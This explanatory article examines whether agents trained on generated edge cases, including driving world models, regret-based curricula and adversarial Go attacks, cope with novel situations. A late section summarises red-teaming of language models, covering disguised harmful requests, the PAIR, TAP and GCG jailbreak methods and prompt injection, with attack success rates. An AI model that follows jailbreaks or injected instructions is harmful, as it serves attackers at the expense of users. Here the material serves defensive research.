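# Do agents trained on AI-generated edge cases cope with situations nobody generated?

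## What are AI-generated edge cases, and how do agents learn from them?

An edge case is a situation that is rare in ordinary operation and hard or dangerous for the machine that meets it. For a driverless car, it might be a broken-down truck facing the wrong way or a flooded street. An AI-generated edge case is one that a computer program has made up so that the machine can practise on it or its developers can see how it copes.

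An agent is a system that observes and acts, and that its developers judge by the outcome of its actions. Robots, driverless cars and language models that use software tools are all agents. An agent's policy is the rule it has learned for turning what it observes into actions. The generator is whatever produces the made-up situations the agent trains on, from a physics simulator with randomised settings to a neural network that draws a street frame by frame. Developers hope that practice on generated scenarios will prepare an agent for the unexpected, but the agent may only become good at whatever its generator tends to produce.

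### Too rare to record, too dangerous to stage

Suppose a hazard turns up once in every 100 million miles of driving. By August 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had covered more than 200 million miles fully autonomously, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Its cars would have met the hazard about twice. Two recordings are not much to learn from, and engineers can't stage a few thousand more with real cars and real pedestrians. Each such hazard has little effect on a fleet's record, but there are so many that together they make up a meaningful share of what a fleet meets. Engineers call these rare hazards the long tail.

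Testing runs into the same scarcity. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths. That would have taken the fleets of the time decades or centuries. If a car has a fatal crash once per 100 million miles on average, the chance that it drives 300 million miles without one is e⁻³, or about 5%. So a developer needs roughly 300 million miles without a fatal crash before it can say with 95% confidence that its car is at least that safe, and it arguably has to start again after a major software update.

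One remedy is to replay existing recordings. Waymo found this insufficient because the recorded traffic moves the same way whatever the car under test does. Engineers call this open-loop simulation. In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users react to the car. If it brakes, the driver behind brakes too, or fails to. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, requires an agent to find out what its own actions lead to, and it can do that only in a closed loop.

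In *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, Liu and David (2026) recommend simulated data as cheap and quick to produce, but observe that it is typically clean and often lacks the noise and rare events of real data. A person or program therefore has to add the rare events.

### What the makers of world models promise

In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (*Genie 3*) announced a Google DeepMind system that seemed to do this on request. Genie 3 is a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens next given an action, so that an agent can act inside its predictions. A user types a description to generate a scene. The user or an agent can then move through the scene, which runs at 24 frames per second. While it runs, the user can type an event, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this feature widens the range of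 "what if" scenarios from which agents can learn to "handle unexpected situations", and they also describe an "unlimited curriculum" for training.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter offered little evidence that training in generated worlds helps agents deal with surprises. They put SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual settings, into generated worlds and gave it goals to reach. This compatibility test showed that an agent can act in such worlds. Their announcement doesn't describe training SIMA there or compare how it dealt with surprises before and after.

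*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the successor on 27 October 2026, and three weeks later *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced that it was available to eligible subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan. Genie 4 adds sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Google's Gemini models now interpret prompts and plan how events should unfold as the simulated world changes. The most relevant new feature for agents is a robotics experiment, which Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page presents as an early application. A Gemini model writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the robot at work. Google DeepMind calls this an "infinite playground" for robotics simulations. So far the experiment demonstrates only rendering, and the page mentions no robot that has learned from it.

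Google DeepMind acknowledges that neither Genie 3 nor Genie 4 models interactions between several independent agents very accurately or reproduces real places exactly. In Genie 4, details and whole objects can drift, more noticeably the longer a simulation runs or the more often the user edits it. A Genie 4 session lasts around a minute, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3. For driving, the weakness with other agents seems more serious than the short sessions, because a near-collision fits easily within a minute and much of the trouble on roads comes from other people. Genie 3's listed limits also included the agent's narrow range of actions. For example, a user can add a flood by typing a prompt, but the agent can do little except move around in it. Genie 4's list no longer includes this limit.

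### Four kinds of generator

Developers generate edge cases with world models, which are recent, and with randomised simulators, searches for failures, and language models. The four methods differ mainly in what determines which scenarios the agent sees.

The simplest is a hand-built simulator whose settings change at random from one scenario to the next, a technique known as domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a network that could locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture, and they wanted to train it for the task on simulated pictures alone. Their simulator made no attempt at realism. For every training image it drew afresh:

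- the positions and textures of the objects, each texture being a flat colour, a gradient or a checker pattern
- the look of the table, the floor and the robot
- the number and placing of the lamps
- up to ten irrelevant objects
- the camera position, within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres

The idea was that, with enough variation in training, the network would handle a real photograph as one more variation. Its average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real webcam images of eight geometric shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on the simulated training data. That was accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp in a cluttered scene, but it is a small example of the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when something trained in simulation has to work in the physical world. Tobin and colleagues also varied the training setup. The number of training images, the number of textures,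 the irrelevant objects and the moving camera all affected the result to some degree, but adding random noise to the pictures did not. The experimenter chooses what varies and by how much, and some things, such as the height of the table, never varied.

Later work randomised the physics as well as the looks. Liu and David give the example of OpenAI's robotic hand, whose policy trained in a simulator with varying object sizes, masses and friction and then worked on the physical hand. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) adds a practical detail that is easy to miss: engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real machine first, so that the random variation spreads out around something close to the truth. The policy then learns to do well on average over the whole spread. Write ξ for one setting of the simulator, p for the distribution that the settings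 come from, and R(π, ξ) for the score of policy π under that setting. Training looks for the π that maximises

E_{ξ∼p}[R(π, ξ)],

the average score over draws from p. A setting that p never produces adds nothing to this average, and a setting that turns up once in a million draws adds next to nothing, unless the score there is enormous. So a great deal depends on coverage, the share of real situations that the generator produces with a useful frequency.

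Some methods search for failures instead of drawing scenarios at random. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes several. In adaptive stress testing, an adversary picks disturbances step by step to drive the system towards a failure. The disturbances must be reasonably probable, because a crash that requires five improbable events at once is of little use to the developer. Fuzzing, a method from software testing, mutates the parameters of a scenario. A tool named AV-Fuzzer does this with a genetic algorithm, which creates new scenarios from the ones that scored as most dangerous. These methods find failures, but the agent must still be trained on them. Closed-loop adversarial training alternates between the two steps: it turns a recorded drive into a dangerous one, improves the policy, and starts again with the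 improved policy. Liu and David describe a related design from robotics, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second learning agent disturbs the main agent as it tries to complete its task. The resulting policies cope better with changes in mass or friction.

Learned world models don't need hand-built scenery. The most developed example for driving is the Waymo World Model, introduced in February 2026. Waymo's engineers started from Genie 3, which had already been trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and trained it further to produce the camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements) that a Waymo car would record. They started from general video because, they argue, a simulator trained only on a company's own drives is limited to what its fleet has recorded. Videos from elsewhere include tornadoes and elephants. It is unclear how well a network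 learns from video how such things behave, rather than just how they look.

Waymo's engineers steer the model in three ways. *Driving actions* make the scene respond to the car, so an engineer can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down when the car strays far from the original route, because no camera recorded the view from there. The World Model fills in the missing view with a plausible guess. *Scene layout* sets the roads, the traffic lights, and the position and behaviour of other road users. *Language* changes the weather or the time of day, or generates an entire scene from scratch. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded on that road. Waymo regards these simulations as the most factual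 because they derive from actual footage.

Finally, a language model can generate scenarios in words, which suits agents that work in language. To train a customer-service agent, for instance, a developer might have one model invent a refund request in which the receipt belongs to somebody else, play the customer, and write the check that determines whether the agent did the right thing. The method also works for driving agents, because a conventional simulator can run a scenario that a language model has written. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) presents a closed loop of "student" and "teacher" language models that produces collision scenarios for testing them. Its many predecessors include ChatSUMO, which automates the writing of scenarios for a traffic simulator.

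In practice, the kinds mix. Waymo's language control uses a written prompt to steer a world model, and a developer could search for prompts that lead to failures.

### One turn of the training loop

One of Waymo's published simulations shows a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant floodwater, with furniture floating in it. Suppose the company wants its driving policy, the Waymo Driver, to learn from this scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training system made up of the Driver, a Simulator, and a Critic that evaluates driving. Adding the World Model's controls to this system gives a loop of six steps.

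1. *Propose a scenario.* An engineer types a description of the flooded street, or takes a recorded drive down a dry one and asks for water. The layout control places the parked cars and the people.
2. *Render it.* The world model produces the first moment of camera and lidar data.
3. *Let the agent act.* The Driver receives the data as though from real sensors and chooses a path: slow down, stop, turn round, or drive in. The world model takes that action as an input and generates the next moment. Rendering and acting alternate until the scenario ends.
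4. *Score the result.* The Critic looks at safety and at traffic law, and also at lesser things such as how comfortable the braking felt.
5. *Update the policy.* The score becomes a reward or a penalty, and reinforcement learning adjusts the Driver's network so that actions with good results become more probable. A single flood changes very little. The effect comes from repetition, and Waymo puts its simulated driving in the tens of billions of miles.
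6. *Choose the next scenario.* It could be a random one, the same flood a little deeper, or something close to whatever the Driver has just got wrong.

Waymo does not say what share of this training runs in the World Model rather than in simulations that need less compute. Its announcement of the World Model includes scenes but no figures for how much the Driver improved by practising on them.

Mistakes can enter at most of these steps. If the simulated car drives unharmed through water that would have ruined a real engine or battery, the Critic scores the wrong outcome and the Driver learns to go ahead. Such a scenario lacks fidelity, the degree to which a generated scenario responds to actions as the real world would. The scoring can also go wrong because Waymo derives the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. It adapts a large version to each role, then trains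 smaller, faster models to imitate it. This is efficient, but a gap in the shared model's knowledge could turn up in all three, and the Critic might then approve a mistake whose consequences the Simulator failed to show. Waymo acknowledges a danger of this general kind, writing that without a robust Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". On the road, a separate layer in the car checks each planned path against physical constraints and traffic laws.

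This inner loop sits inside an outer one that starts from real driving. The Critic picks out poor behaviour in the fleet's logs, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the improved Driver goes through the Simulator and a safety review before release. The Waymo Driver has therefore never been trained on generated edge cases alone. Its record on public roads reflects both loops, so measuring how much the generated floods and elephants contributed would take a separate experiment.

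### Five degrees of novelty

A developer who reports that an agent copes with "unseen" scenarios can mean almost anything by the word. The usual technical term, "out of distribution", means unlike the training data, which is just as vague unless the developer specifies how the scenarios differ. It helps to sort tests by how far they are from the training data. A car that practised in a world model and then meets a flooded street can again serve as the example.

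1. **A new draw from the same generator.** The car trained on thousands of generated floods. The test is another one from the same world model, at dusk instead of noon, with the water a little higher.
2. **A held-out category from the same generator.** The developers kept every flood out of training and let the car practise on snow, fire and fallen trees. Then they test it on floods from the same world model.
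3. **A different generator.** The car trained on the world model's floods, and the test floods come from a physics simulator that another team built and that played no part in training. This is a held-out generator test. The water reflects light differently, and other cars behave differently in it.
4. **A real situation of a known type.** A storm floods an actual street. Floods were on the developers' list, but this water is real, and so is whatever lies under it.
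5. **A real situation of a type nobody listed.** A storage tank bursts and fills the street with molasses, as one did in Boston in 1919. It looks a bit like a flood and it does not behave like one.

The molasses no longer belongs to this last degree, because once somebody writes a situation down, a developer can type it into a generator, and it becomes a known type. The same is true of Waymo's elephant. If a Waymo car one day meets a real elephant, that will be a real situation of a known type.

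The list orders situations by their distance from training, which does not always match their difficulty. A hostile simulator from another team can be harder than a shallow puddle on a real street. A good result on new draws from the same generator is no evidence that an agent can cope with molasses, so the rest of the text gives the degree with every result. For example, Tobin and colleagues' 1.5 centimetres is a result at degree 4, real images of a known type. It is respectable for a network that had to find simple shapes on a table but did not have to make decisions. The Genie 3 announcement's "unexpected situations" sounds like degree 5, but the announcement contains no test of learning at any degree.

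Waymo has one of the industry's most capable generators, but it does not expect the generator alone to cover everything its cars will meet. The last of its ten lessons is that there is "no substitute" for miles driven with no human in the car, partly because those miles expose novel situations that a simulation might have simplified away.

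## How are the hard cases chosen, and does mastering them protect against others?

A generator can produce millions of scenarios, so a developer has to choose which ones the agent should practise on. Domain randomisation chooses them at random, which wastes much of the practice. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in small simulated worlds such as mazes and obstacle courses, where they call each configuration of the simulator a level.

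In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) scattered blocks at random over a grid and trained an agent to find a goal among them. Random blocks hardly ever line up into walls or corridors, so the agent got very little practice with maze-like layouts. Random generation can also produce environments that are too difficult to be useful. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated two-legged walker on random stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Most training methods performed poorly, probably because the walker could learn nothing from so much of that terrain. It lost 100 points for falling over, and an agent penalised this way may learn to stand still.

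Trivial and impossible levels are both poor training material because reinforcement learning works by comparing outcomes. If the agent succeeds at every attempt, or fails at every attempt, there is hardly anything to compare.

Training on the very hardest levels can fail because an adversary rewarded for the agent's failures tends to build levels that nobody could solve. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the adversary walled off the goal. In another of their experiments, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper. The experimenters capped those forces for 300 rounds, gradually raising the cap. After they removed the cap, the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

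### Regret and a second agent

Regret is the best score achievable in a level minus the score the agent obtained there. In the notation used above for domain randomisation, where R(π, ξ) is the score of policy π under setting ξ,

Regret(π, ξ) = max_{π′} R(π′, ξ) − R(π, ξ).

Regret is zero on impossible levels, because no policy could have done better, and on levels the agent has mastered. It is high on levels that some policy could solve but the agent can't.

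Nobody knows the best achievable score without already having the best policy, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together: a protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants; an antagonist, which attempts the same levels; and an adversary, which builds the levels. One round goes as follows.

1. The adversary builds a level by placing the starting point, the goal and then the blocks, one at a time.
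2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the adversary and the antagonist for high regret and the protagonist for low regret.

The adversary now earns nothing for walling off the goal, since both agents score zero. Making levels needlessly hard doesn't help it either. Quicker solutions score higher, so the antagonist's lead is largest on the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find harder levels, which form a curriculum without anyone having to write one.

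Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes that a person had designed. In Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, against 10% for agents trained with a worst-case adversary and none for agents trained on random levels. In Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other agents in none. These percentages are rough because each method had only five training runs, with ten trials per agent. The test mazes used the same blocks and the same kind of grid as the training levels, so the adversary could in principle have built them. The results therefore concern degree 2, a held-out category from the same generator.

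### What minimax regret guarantees

PAIRED comes with a theorem. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium, at which the protagonist can't improve by changing its policy and neither can the adversary and antagonist, acting as a team. Then the protagonist's policy is one that minimises

max_{ξ∈Ξ} Regret(π, ξ),

its largest regret over Ξ, the set of all levels the adversary can build. This is the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed for decisions in which the probabilities are unknown. Dennis and colleagues also prove something more tangible. If success and failure are far enough apart in score, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level, then minimax regret selects a policy that does so too.

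A small example shows how the rule differs from training on the average. The generator produces three levels equally often, and two policies have the following regrets on them.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Policy 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

A developer who minimises average regret picks policy 1, while one who minimises the largest regret picks policy 2 and accepts worse performance on levels A and B. The average depends on how often each level turns up. If level C is a share q of the draws, policy 1 has an average regret of 0.1 + 0.5q, which exceeds policy 2's 0.3 only when q is above 40%. An edge case is far rarer than that, so averaging would nearly always favour policy 1. Minimax regret ignores how often level C occurs, which seems right if failing it means a fatal crash.

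If we add level D, a flooded maze, and the generator has no water, Policy 2's regret on level D could be 0 or 1 without changing either calculation, because the maximum covers only levels in Ξ, which doesn't include level D. A developer could therefore have a sound proof of worst-case robustness without knowing how the policy handles floods.

Reaching an equilibrium is a further condition, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that several agents learning at once may never do so. In practice the adversary is the weak point, because it places dozens of blocks before it gets a single reward and then has to learn which of them made the level good.

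### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritised level replay, which Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses no adversary. A random generator proposes levels, the agent tries them, and a program gives each one a score that stands in for regret. High-scoring levels go into a buffer. The agent trains on levels drawn from the buffer, with preference for high scores and for levels it hasn't seen for a while. In the robust version, the agent tries new random levels only so they can be scored, and learns only from the buffer. It learns more this way, despite training on less data.

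There is no antagonist here, so the score has to come from the agent's own record. One common choice is positive value loss, which *TRACED* (2025) writes for an attempt of T steps as

(1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k , 0 ).

As it acts, the agent forecasts the reward still to come. The term δ_k is the surprise at step k, or how much better things went than forecast, and the factor (γλ)^{k−t} gives later surprises less weight. The formula averages the positive surprises and ignores the negative ones. The agent presumably has more to learn from a level where it keeps beating its own forecast. Another choice, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the forecast from the agent's best score so far on the level.

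Random proposals become less useful as the agent improves, because a random generator rarely produces a level that is hard in an interesting way. ACCEL, the method of Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, therefore makes small edits to levels that have already scored high on estimated regret. It starts from simple levels, such as empty rooms, which turn into elaborate mazes over thousands of edits. After the agent has trained on a level from the buffer, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks, tests the agent on the result, and keeps the edited level if its estimated regret is high. This relies on small edits usually changing regret only slightly, so that levels similar to a high-regret level tend to have high regret too.

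ACCEL agents solved 53% of procedurally generated mazes that were an order of magnitude larger than those they had trained on. Agents trained with prioritised level replay solved 25%, and the remaining methods failed. The successful agents had roughly learned to follow the left-hand wall. This rule generalises to mazes of any size, but only if the walls all connect, so it would fail to reach a goal inside a free-standing ring of walls.

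The walker experiment gives a cleaner measure of how far mastery spreads. In one version, the training terrain contained stumps, pits and rough ground but never stairs. After training, ACCEL walkers got past stumps in 44% of trials, pits in 61% and rough ground in 73%. They succeeded in only 12% of trials on stairs, which count as degree 2 because the whole category was held out. Walkers trained with prioritised level replay succeeded on stairs in 2%, so ACCEL's harder curriculum did help, but most of its walkers' skill did not transfer to stairs. ACCEL walkers also succeeded in 12% of trials on terrain that combined high stumps, wide pits and very rough ground, all of them within the generator's range.

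### Levels the agent solves half the time

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether the usual scores measure regret. They took an agent trained with prioritised level replay to steer a simulated robot around obstacles, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared the scores with the agent's success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, and positive value loss was so noisy that it favoured mastered levels along with useful ones. As a result, the agent spent much of its training on things it could already do. Rutherford and colleagues suspect this happens because both formulas depend on the agent's prediction of how well it will do, and a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't predict this accurately.

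They replaced the regret estimate with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is now the agent's success rate on a level. The factor p is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the product is also the variance of the score, so it is highest where the agent is most inconsistent. The table compares learnability with true regret for a solvable level scored this way.

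| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Regret 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The resulting method, sampling for learnability, by default draws 5,000 random levels, runs the current policy on them, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of each training batch comes from those and half from fresh random levels. After 50 updates, the method repeats the selection.

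Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels, ran each agent ten times on each, and picked out the levels where that agent did worst. They then ran the agent again on those levels so that bad luck wouldn't count against it. The training methods did about equally well on average across all the robot levels, but sampling for learnability was clearly ahead of the established methods on the worst ones. This test is stricter than an average, but it is degree 1 because the levels came from the training generator.

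True regret did about as well when Rutherford and colleagues computed it on levels they knew to be solvable, so the theory behind PAIRED seems sound and the problem seems to be the estimates. When solvability was unknown, using 1 − p led back to impossible levels. Learnability avoids them but, as the top of the table shows, it gives zero to any level the agent never solves, whether the level is impossible or just very hard. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises learnability for this and trains a classifier to estimate which levels are feasible.

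The bottom row is arguably a bigger worry for anyone building cars. A car that handles a sudden cut-in 97 times out of 100 crashes the other three times, yet its learnability score counts that scenario as nearly mastered. The score measures where an agent will learn fastest, which is sensible in a maze but isn't the same as measuring where the agent is dangerous.

### Newer selectors, and language models that write levels

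The successors mostly try to improve the regret estimate or the generator. *TRACED* adds information about how the agent's surroundings change from step to step and a measure of how training on one level affects performance on others. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that existing estimates still miss the challenging levels, particularly where a few rare settings demand a much more complicated policy, which is close to a definition of an edge case. They propose a new estimate and a generator that receives more frequent feedback as it builds, and report that the advantage grows with the size of the environment.

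Hard cases are more difficult to choose when other agents are involved. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis, describes MAESTRO, a method that selects levels and opponents jointly for two-player games. In a sample of laser-tag and car-racing levels, combining the hardest level with the hardest opponent did not produce the highest regret. A developer who picks the road first and the other drivers afterwards could likewise miss the worst combination.

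All these methods search a space that a programmer defined in advance, whereas a language model can write new code. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a model writes executable training environments for an agent in a game world and revises them based on the agent's progress. Mean return rose by 17% over earlier methods, and the agent had some success on tasks where those methods had none. The model also began removing resources it had supplied earlier once the agent could cope without them, as a teacher might, though nobody had programmed it to do so. Models with better reasoning wrote better curricula. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a similar system, Eurekaverse, whose generated obstacle courses taught parkour skills that carried over to a real robot, a result at degree 4. Code can describe far more levels than block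 positions can, so fewer levels are out of reach. But the minimax theorem becomes less useful, because no search comes close to finding the worst program a language model could write.

### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spots

In the experiments so far, nobody looked for the trained agent's remaining weaknesses. Researchers have searched for such weaknesses most thoroughly in Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, a way of generating ever harder opponents.

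Wang and colleagues' attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't see the network's weights. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. After Wang and colleagues added a hard-coded rule against premature passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

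They trained another attacker against the patched program. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo gets stronger as it examines more positions, or "visits", per move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human, yet the ring attack won 97% of games against the unpatched program and 96% against the patched one. At ten million visits the attack still won 72% of games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker itself was weak enough to lose to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

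KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions, beginning in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against versions trained this way, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined whether three more serious defences would hold.

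KataGo's network of December 2023 had received over twice as much training on ring positions as the one Wang and colleagues had beaten, and it never lost to the original attacker. Further training of the attacker, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, raised its win rate from 0% to as much as 92%. The attacker won less often when KataGo searched more deeply. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports win rates of 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another attacker, which didn't rely on rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits. After the developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, a new ring attack won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.

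Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the first eight attackers, but the ninth won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. They also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. Using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

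KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it still lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one that changed the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it. Human players find these differences subtle and defend against all the variations about equally well. The retrained programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without fully grasping the general pattern. In the arms race, the attacks that succeeded came from the same algorithm as those KataGo had practised against, so the defence failed at degree 1 or 2, before anyone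 had changed the generator.

There are two reasons not to apply this directly to floods and fallen trees. First, an attacker picks situations to exploit a particular victim's weaknesses, whereas a car only needs to survive the floods that happen, which are a much milder selection than the worst flood an optimiser could design for it. Second, defending against any one fixed attack was easy, and known hazards are fixed in the same way. On the other hand, Go enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, apparently without anybody exploiting either the passing trick or the rings, even though an amateur could learn to exploit such a weakness. A car might similarly drive for years without incident and still have a serious weakness.

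Adding random variety to training doesn't seem to substitute for finding an agent's weaknesses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied agents that had learned simple card games by self-play, and an attacker that removed some of their legal moves at well-chosen moments. Under attack, an undefended agent averaged −2.45. One variant of training with moves missing at random improved this to −1.82, but another, which used a fixed set of random restrictions, gave −2.64, no better than no defence.

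### Searches that keep finding the same failure

Each of the nine rounds of the Go arms race produced a ring attack, and none produced the separate attack that gave away stones. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe the same tendency in a generator that searches for driving scenarios with high loss, meaning scenarios in which the driving policy does badly. Many different scenarios produce the same loss. For example, a car might collide because it noticed the other vehicle too late, or because it noticed in time but steered erratically. A score that registers only the collision doesn't distinguish the two, so a generator that can reliably produce the first gains nothing by finding the second. It may settle on a narrow family of crashes that are easy to cause, or exploit quirks of the simulator. Retraining then corrects how the policy handles that family.

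SPHINX diagnoses the policy before generating any scenarios. For each frame of a simulated drive, it records which parts of the image influenced the decision, how much of that influence came from irrelevant things such as buildings, how uncertain the steering and braking were, and how abruptly they changed. It groups suspicious frames into short episodes. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then labels each episode reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and describes what went wrong. A language model turns the diagnosis into new scenarios. The system discards any that won't run, that break the laws of physics or traffic, or that don't reproduce the diagnosed fault, then retrains the policy on the rest.

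In one example, a car facing a wrong-way driver kept applying the accelerator and braked fully only in the last of the frames shown. After retraining, it released the accelerator and braked early. Across five types of dangerous scene and four driving policies, average success rates rose from 22–37% to 86–93%. Retraining the same policies with two rival generators, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, raised the rates to only 42–70%.

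These are large gains, but the test scenes were critical scenarios pooled from all the generators under comparison. For a policy trained with SPHINX, some of the test was therefore degree 1 and some degree 3. The results are broken down by type of scene, not by generator, so they don't show how much of the gain remains on scenes from the other generators. The whole experiment took place in simulation, and none of the five scene types was held out.

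Quality-diversity search addresses the narrowness more directly by storing different kinds of failure separately. Samvelyan's thesis applies it to TiZero, a leading agent for a football video game. His method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the ball's position. For each cell, it keeps the situation with the highest regret found so far, where regret is how much better a reference policy would have done from the same position. It repeats this for several reference policies. To find new situations, MADRID slightly alters a stored one and keeps the result if its regret is higher than that of the situation already stored for that part of the pitch. Situations compete only within a cell, so a severe failure near one goal can't displace a milder one in midfield.

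MADRID's search found varied situations in which TiZero did worse than policies it ought to match, including some in which it was caught by the offside rule. The Go attackers had to learn a strategy for beating their victim, whereas MADRID only rearranges the starting position and sorts the weaknesses it finds by features the researcher has chosen. Sorting by ball position guarantees variety in ball position, but the search would find a weakness that depends on something else, such as tired players, only by luck. The football study also didn't train TiZero on the situations it found, so it doesn't show whether training on such a varied collection would have protected TiZero against failures outside it.

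### Where the protection did carry over

The most encouraging results come from language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes AdvGame, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests while a second model learns to disguise them. The test after training used three established attack methods from elsewhere (PAIR, TAP and GCG), which makes it a held-out generator test, at degree 3. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

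| Attack | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's own attacker | 56% | 11% |
| PAIR | 45% | 7% |
| TAP | 49% | 10% |
| GCG | 62% | 25% |

The protection carried over almost completely to PAIR and TAP, which ended up no more successful than the attacker used in training. Like that attacker, both produce prompts that a person could read. The model gained less against GCG, which typically produces strings of gibberish. An older self-play defence did slightly better against GCG, at 23%, but was far weaker against PAIR and TAP. Training against one generator therefore protected against others, and more so against those whose output resembled its own.

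*GPT-Red* (2026) reports a similar carry-over at larger scale for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads during a task. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose almost continuously as it and the attacker trained against each other, and attackers that were also learning produced the most robust defenders. Under one training method, the attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, so keeping the attacks varied took some care.

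The contrast with Go may partly reflect how hard the tests were. PAIR, TAP and GCG adjust their prompts to the model they are attacking, but nobody trained a new attacker from scratch against the finished AdvGame model using a sizeable fraction of the computing power used to train it. Tseng and colleagues did this to KataGo, which had also looked safe against every attack it had already faced.

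## Can a generator produce situations outside its own training data?

However cleverly a developer selects scenarios, the agent can only practise on those that the generator produces. How much this matters depends on three numbers. Let c be the generator's coverage, f_in the agent's failure rate in situations that the generator covers, and f_out its failure rate in all the others. The agent's overall failure rate in real situations is

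f = c · f_in + (1 − c) · f_out.

Suppose coverage is 99% and the agent fails in 20% of uncovered situations. The table shows what happens as the agent improves on the covered ones.

| Failure rate inside coverage | Failures from covered situations | Failures from uncovered situations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.20% | 1.19% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
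| 0% | 0% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

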